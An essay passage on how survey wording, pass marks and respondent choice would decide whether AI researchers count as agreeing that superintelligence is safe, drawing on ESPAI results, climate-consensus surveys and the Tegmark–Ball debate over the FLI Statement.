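The method would be especially useful for the questions about tasks and occupations, where it is unclear whether respondents think they are forecasting the same event. A researcher who answers 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations might say she pictured only desk work when she read "tasks", which would show that the two questions meant different things to her. Or she might say she sees no reason for the gap and wants to change one of the dates, which would indicate a framing effect.

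Reconciling conflicting answers takes time, so fewer people would finish the survey, and those who did might be unusually interested in the subject. Some respondents would split the difference just to remove the conflict, which means they would do the averaging instead of the surveyor. Others would defend whatever they wrote first. Reconciling can also produce a forecast that is consistent but wrong.

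Random assignment can help with the second of these problems. Half the respondents would see the fixed-years version first, and the other half would see the fixed-probabilities version first. If both halves ended up with similar dates, and their explanations showed that they had done more than average their two answers, researchers would appear to have a rough view that careful questioning can bring out. If the final dates still depended on which version came first, that would be good evidence that researchers had no settled opinion even after reflection.

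## Could any single wording certify that superintelligence is safe?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It has more than 71,000 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

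If governments adopted the Statement, somebody would have to find out whether scientists agree, and the obvious way is to ask them, though the Statement doesn't mention surveys. Agreement would be necessary for lifting the ban but not sufficient, because the words "not lifted before" leave governments free to keep the ban even after scientists agree.

### Turning the clause into a question

A surveyor would first have to define superintelligence. The Statement describes it as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026) writes "most cognitive tasks" in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. An AI that beats everyone at science and programming but can't run a company might count as superintelligence under the second definition but not the first.

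ESPAI's questions about catastrophe use neither definition. The basic question covers all "future AI advances", and the five-outcome question assumes HLMI, which only has to do every task somewhat better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 282 respondents how soon after HLMI there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. Assuming HLMI is therefore not the same as assuming superintelligence.

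The question also has to specify whether respondents should assume that the system gets built. Suppose a researcher thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of being built and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. She would put the overall risk from superintelligence at 6%. But the clause is about what happens if developers build it, and her answer to that is 30%.

Some signatories have changed "will be done safely" to "can". A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, describes the condition as consensus that superintelligence "can be developed safely". The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introducing *Superintelligence*, also writes "can". People could agree that superintelligence can be developed safely without agreeing that it will be. Similarly, an engineer may be sure that a safe reactor design exists and still doubt that the cheapest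 builder will follow it.

"Safely" could cover anything from job losses to extinction, since the Statement's introduction lists economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and threats to national security among the concerns. Bengio, quoted by Hardin, wants AI to be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even if someone tries to misuse it. "Controllably" doesn't specify who is in control, so it would apply to a superintelligence that obeyed one dictator perfectly, though few of the signatories would call that safe.

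The period a question covers can change an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate about the Statement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, cites a rule that a company must show by calculation, before building a nuclear reactor, that it would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. That is at most a 0.01% chance in any one year, but about 1% over a century. Two respondents who agree about the danger could give answers a hundred times apart if one is thinking of the first year and the other of the whole century.

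Asking researchers whether they agree that superintelligence will be safe avoids numbers, but lets each of them apply their own standard of safety. One researcher might call a 1% risk safe, while another might call it reckless. If the question asks for a probability instead, somebody has to set the standard openly by deciding how low the probability must be and how many researchers must give an answer that low. "Broad consensus" could mean two thirds of them, nine tenths, or nearly all.

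The result also depends on which scientists' answers count. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer to ESPAI's extinction questions was 10% among researchers who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. Under a rule that most researchers must put the risk below 10%, AI would pass if only the second group's answers counted, but not if only the first group's did.

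The condition about public support has the same problems. In the institute's poll of Americans, 64% wanted developers to hold off on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark turned the 5% into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts anyone undecided as an opponent.

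### One researcher, three answers

Suppose a researcher thinks that ten more years of work would produce a reliable way of controlling superintelligence, but that companies would not wait that long if the ban ended today. She gives a 70% chance that the first developer would lose control. In that case she expects people to survive without much say over their future, and puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 3%. Here are three questions a surveyor might plausibly ask her:

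| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Can superintelligence be developed safely and controllably? | Yes |
| If the ban ended today, would the first developer of superintelligence keep it under control? | Probably not (30%) |
| If the ban ended today and a company built superintelligence, how likely is it that human extinction would follow within ten years? | About 2% (70% of 3%) |

Her answers are consistent. She would count as thinking superintelligence can be safe in a survey that asked exactly that, and also in one that asked about extinction and set the limit at 10%. But she expects the people who build it to lose control of it, which is what the Statement's signatories want to prevent. Of the three questions, the one about the first developer is closest to "will be done safely and controllably".

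### Applying a pass mark to the 2023 answers

ESPAI never asked whether superintelligence would be safe, but its four questions about catastrophe can show how much a verdict would depend on wording. Take the rule that most researchers must put the risk below 10%. The margins below cover the variation that chance would produce 19 times out of 20:

| Question | People | Gave less than 10% | Margin (points) | Result |
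|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 62% | 2 | Pass |
| Basic | 1,321 | 53% | 3 | Pass |
| Loss of control | 661 | 49% | 4 | Fail |
| 100-year limit | 655 | 59% | 4 | Pass |

Three wordings pass and one narrowly fails. All four would have passed if about seven of the 661 people in the loss-of-control group had answered 5% instead of 10%. Chance could easily cause a shortfall that small, since even if exactly half of all such researchers would give less than 10%, a random group of 661 would show 49% or less about three times in ten. The basic question's pass, at 53%, isn't secure either, because its margin of error extends almost down to 50%.

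Chance does not explain why 49% of researchers answered below 10% when asked about loss of control and 59% did when the question had a 100-year limit. If the wording made no difference, random assignment would produce a ten-point gap only about once in several thousand splits. A government that had chosen the question with the 100-year limit would have found a clear majority below 10%, but it would have found no majority with the question about loss of control.

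Taken together, the verdicts don't make sense, since AI passes on all causes combined and fails on one of them.

Changing "below 10%" to "no more than 10%" would let the loss-of-control wording pass, so all four wordings would pass. The median answer to that question was exactly 10%, so more than half of that group answered 10% or less. The result also depends on the required share of researchers. If that share were between 49% and 62%, some wordings would pass and others would fail. If the rule required two thirds, every wording would fail.

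All of these versions are too lenient for a technology that might kill everyone, because someone who puts the risk at 9% still counts as a vote for safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal from supporters of a halt, calls even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, noting that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

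Suppose that certifying safety requires nine in ten researchers to put the risk below 1%. The published results show that all four wordings fail this test. On every question, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, so at most half gave less than 1%. That is at least 40 points short of the required 90%, about ten times the largest margin in the table.

Answers from the researchers who did not reply would probably not change this result. About 15% of those invited took part, and at most half of them put the risk below 1%. For 90% of everyone invited to put it below 1%, at least 97% of the people who did not reply would have to do so.

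The verdict therefore depends on wording mainly when opinion is close to the pass mark. How close depends on how much a new wording could move the answers. A format with odds and examples of rare events lowered the college graduates' median estimates by a factor of hundreds of thousands, but ESPAI has not tried it on AI researchers. For the researchers to pass the strict rule, everyone who had answered between 1% and 10% would have to drop below 1%, along with roughly three quarters or more of those who had answered 10% or higher. That seems unlikely, but only an experiment could rule it out.

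### Refuting a consensus and establishing one

A survey can refute a claimed consensus more easily than it can establish one. If researchers agree that a technology is safe, nearly all of them should say so in response to any fair question, so one fair question on which a large minority disagrees is enough to refute the claim. To establish the consensus, a surveyor would also have to show that no other fair question would reveal such disagreement.

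Katja Grace relies on this asymmetry when she argues that even rough guesses can disprove the idea that nobody in AI worries about existential risk. The 2023 results support her. Even on the question that produced the least concern, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, so AI researchers did not agree that year that the danger was negligible.

But a question can also create disagreement that wasn't there before. Suppose the rule is that 90% of respondents must answer below 1%. If enough people wrote 1% or 2% just because a surveyor asked, the survey would find no consensus even if one existed in every other sense. And if only 5% of respondents carelessly misread a question about safety and gave high numbers, they would use up half of the disagreement that the rule allows.

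People might also answer differently if their answers had consequences. ESPAI respondents knew their numbers would appear in a paper. In a survey that could end a ban, a researcher whose company wants to build superintelligence would have a reason to write 0.1%, and a colleague who wants the ban to stay would have a reason to write 50%. Under the nine-in-ten rule, a consensus would be too easy to refute, because slightly more than a tenth of respondents could block it by coordinating their answers.

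The same standard applies to ban supporters' claim of consensus. The treaty proposal asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat that should be addressed, and cites the 38% as part of its evidence. The other 62% gave less than 10% on the same question. A researcher who gives 3% may still want the threat addressed, so these answers don't refute the claim, but they don't show how widely researchers agree with it either.

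Tegmark makes a more specific claim in the debate, that most scientists who work on the problem agree they have "no clue at the moment" how to control something vastly smarter than people. ESPAI had no direct question about this, but two of its results suggest that many researchers doubt how well people will understand and control AI. In 2023, 57% of those who read Stuart Russell's argument about literal-minded AI considered the problem it describes harder or much harder than other problems in AI. And 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Someone can hold either view and still believe that researchers will find a way to control superintelligence before anyone builds it.

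### Requiring several wordings to pass

If no single wording can be trusted, a government could choose several, publish them and the pass mark before anyone answers, and lift the ban only if the results for every wording meet that mark. Publishing first would stop officials from choosing the most convenient wording after seeing the results. ESPAI's organizers already do part of this, since they preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis.

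The 2023 answers would have failed such a test under the below-10% rule because of the loss-of-control question. Failing seems right when the verdict depends on seven people. A wording effect would also be less likely to end the ban by accident, since it would have to change the answers to every question enough to pass.

The cost is that a real majority can fail by chance. Suppose that 52% of researchers would give less than 10% on each of four questions, and that a separate random group of 660 people answers each one. Any one group has about an 85% chance of showing a majority. The chance that all four do is

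0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.52

so the test would wrongly fail nearly half the time. If the true share were 55%, all four groups would show a majority about 98% of the time. The problem is therefore serious only near the pass mark, and larger groups would reduce it.

Whoever chooses the questions can still strongly influence the result. An official who wants the ban to last can add a question that no technology could pass, such as whether superintelligence might ever harm anyone, while one who wants it lifted can include four versions of the mildest question and call them a robust set. It would help if supporters and opponents of the ban wrote the questions together, as long as each side could reject a question only by explaining why a safe system would fail it or a dangerous one would pass.

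Surveyors would also need to test the set of questions on a familiar technology. A commenter on thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by one of the signatories, asks whether any technology from fire to cellphones ever met the Statement's two conditions. Surveyors could ask aviation engineers similar questions about passenger aircraft. If aircraft didn't pass, requiring superintelligence to pass would amount to a permanent ban, whatever the officials had intended.

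No set of questions can remove the objection that agreement among researchers is not evidence of safety. Researchers who have read the same papers and work under the same pressures can all make the same mistake, and a better-worded survey would only measure that mistake more precisely. Tegmark said in the debate that six years earlier, most professors he knows wrongly thought AI able to master language was probably decades away. ESPAI's respondents also had little time to find such mistakes, and only 10% of them said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

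This objection is stronger against using a survey to lift a ban than against keeping the ban. If researchers disagree, at least some of them must be wrong about the danger, and a government has a reason to keep the ban until it knows which ones. Even if they agree, the government still has to find out why.

### What happened with climate surveys

Climate science has had a similar argument for years. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of 3,146 earth scientists, in which 82% agreed that human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. Among the 77 respondents who specialized in climate science and published mostly on climate change, 75 agreed, or 97%. Critics objected that "significant" was too weak. Scientists could say yes whether they thought people had caused a fifth of the warming or all of it.

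Later surveys used stronger wordings. In 2012 Bart Verheggen and colleagues asked 1,868 scientists how much of the warming since the mid-twentieth century came from greenhouse gases. About two thirds answered more than half. Many of the others gave no figure, and critics disputed whether to count them as disagreeing. Among respondents with more than ten climate papers, the team reported 90% agreement that greenhouse gases were the dominant cause. In 2021 Krista Myers and colleagues reported that 91% of 2,780 earth scientists thought the planet was warming mostly because of human activity. The share was nearly 99% among 153 confirmed climate experts, and 100% among those who had published at least 20 climate papers between 2015 and 2019.

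The figures for scientists in general changed with the wording, but those for the best-published specialists stayed at or above 90% even when "significant" became "mostly". That is well above any reasonable pass mark, whereas the 2023 answers about AI fall far short of the strict one.

A critic can make a strong consensus seem to disappear by choosing a narrow definition of it. John Cook and colleagues rated the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers in 2013 and found that 97% of those that took a position on human-caused warming endorsed it. David Legates and colleagues then counted only the abstracts that explicitly attributed most of the warming to people, and found 41, or 0.3% of the total. Most of the other authors had no reason to discuss the cause of the warming in an abstract. Anyone who could choose the definition after seeing the data could have reported either number.

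The best template for a question about superintelligence may be a 2013 statement about climate change rather than any question in the surveys. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research for governments, judged it "extremely likely" (a probability of at least 95%) that human influence had been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. That sentence specifies the event, the size of the human contribution, the period and the level of confidence, and the report's chapters give the evidence. An equivalent sentence about superintelligence would have to name the kind of system, the developers, the harm and the time limit.

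But it would be much harder to support. Climate scientists were explaining warming they had already measured, while researchers judging superintelligence before it exists would be making a forecast. ESPAI's forecasts have moved by decades when the question changed.

### How supporters would judge safety, and what critics reply

In the debate, Tegmark proposes a safety review, not a survey. He compares AI with medicines, which US companies can't sell until the Food and Drug Administration has approved them. An AI company would measure its system's harms and benefits and present the results to independent experts with no financial stake, who would decide whether the harms were small enough. A powerful system would also have to meet a standard for control. Tegmark thinks lawmakers could set these requirements without defining superintelligence, by listing outcomes that society won't accept,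 such as the overthrow of the US government.

This would solve some of the problems with a survey, because the experts would judge a particular system, examine evidence about it and have time to question the company. But a panel's approval is not obviously a "broad scientific consensus", and its members would still have to vote on a worded statement. If one member took "under control" to mean for a year and another took it to mean forever, they could agree about every fact and still vote differently.

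Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who argued against Tegmark, considers the concept of superintelligence too vague to regulate. He expects that by about 2030 an AI system could solve the outstanding problems in mathematics and outperform every lawyer and programmer without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. A law that defined superintelligence might ban that system along with the dangerous ones. He also argues that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check specific claims about a plane's parts, such as the materials in a turbine, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Ball doubts that anyone can write similar claims for a system that can do almost anything.

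His most serious objection to any test of consensus is that researchers can't judge superintelligence by speculation alone. They would have to build at least large parts of it in a restricted setting. A strict ban would prevent the research that could justify lifting it, while an exception for approved researchers would give one group a monopoly on a dangerous technology. Tegmark's process avoids part of this problem because a company presents evidence about a system it has designed, but the company would still need permission to build enough of the system to collect that evidence.

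thezvi reports that Ball would have kept quiet if the Statement had called for a permanent ban, because his concern was the idea of waiting until superintelligence is "proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised. He had assumed that the authors included the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

Other supporters reply that the Statement doesn't have to settle these details. Tegmark points out that people called for a ban on child labor without first defining "child" or "labor". Ball answers that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice. thezvi regards the Statement as a way for people to see how many others share their concern, rather than as a policy, and thinks that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence is safe and that developers can at most reduce the risk to an acceptable level. On that view, whether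 superintelligence "will be safe" is the wrong question, and it would be better to ask how large the remaining risk is.

The treaty proposal would leave the decision to governments. It would delay superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers have put adequate safeguards in place. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement. The proposal argues against trusting regulators or an international standards body to certify a system today, on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

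Asking for the size of the risk is useful only if respondents have a basis for their numbers. During the debate, Ball put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark had cited the same figure as the yearly limit for a reactor meltdown, which a company has to support with a detailed calculation. A survey would not distinguish between the two figures, and Ball's answer would count as "safe" even under the rule that requires less than 1%.
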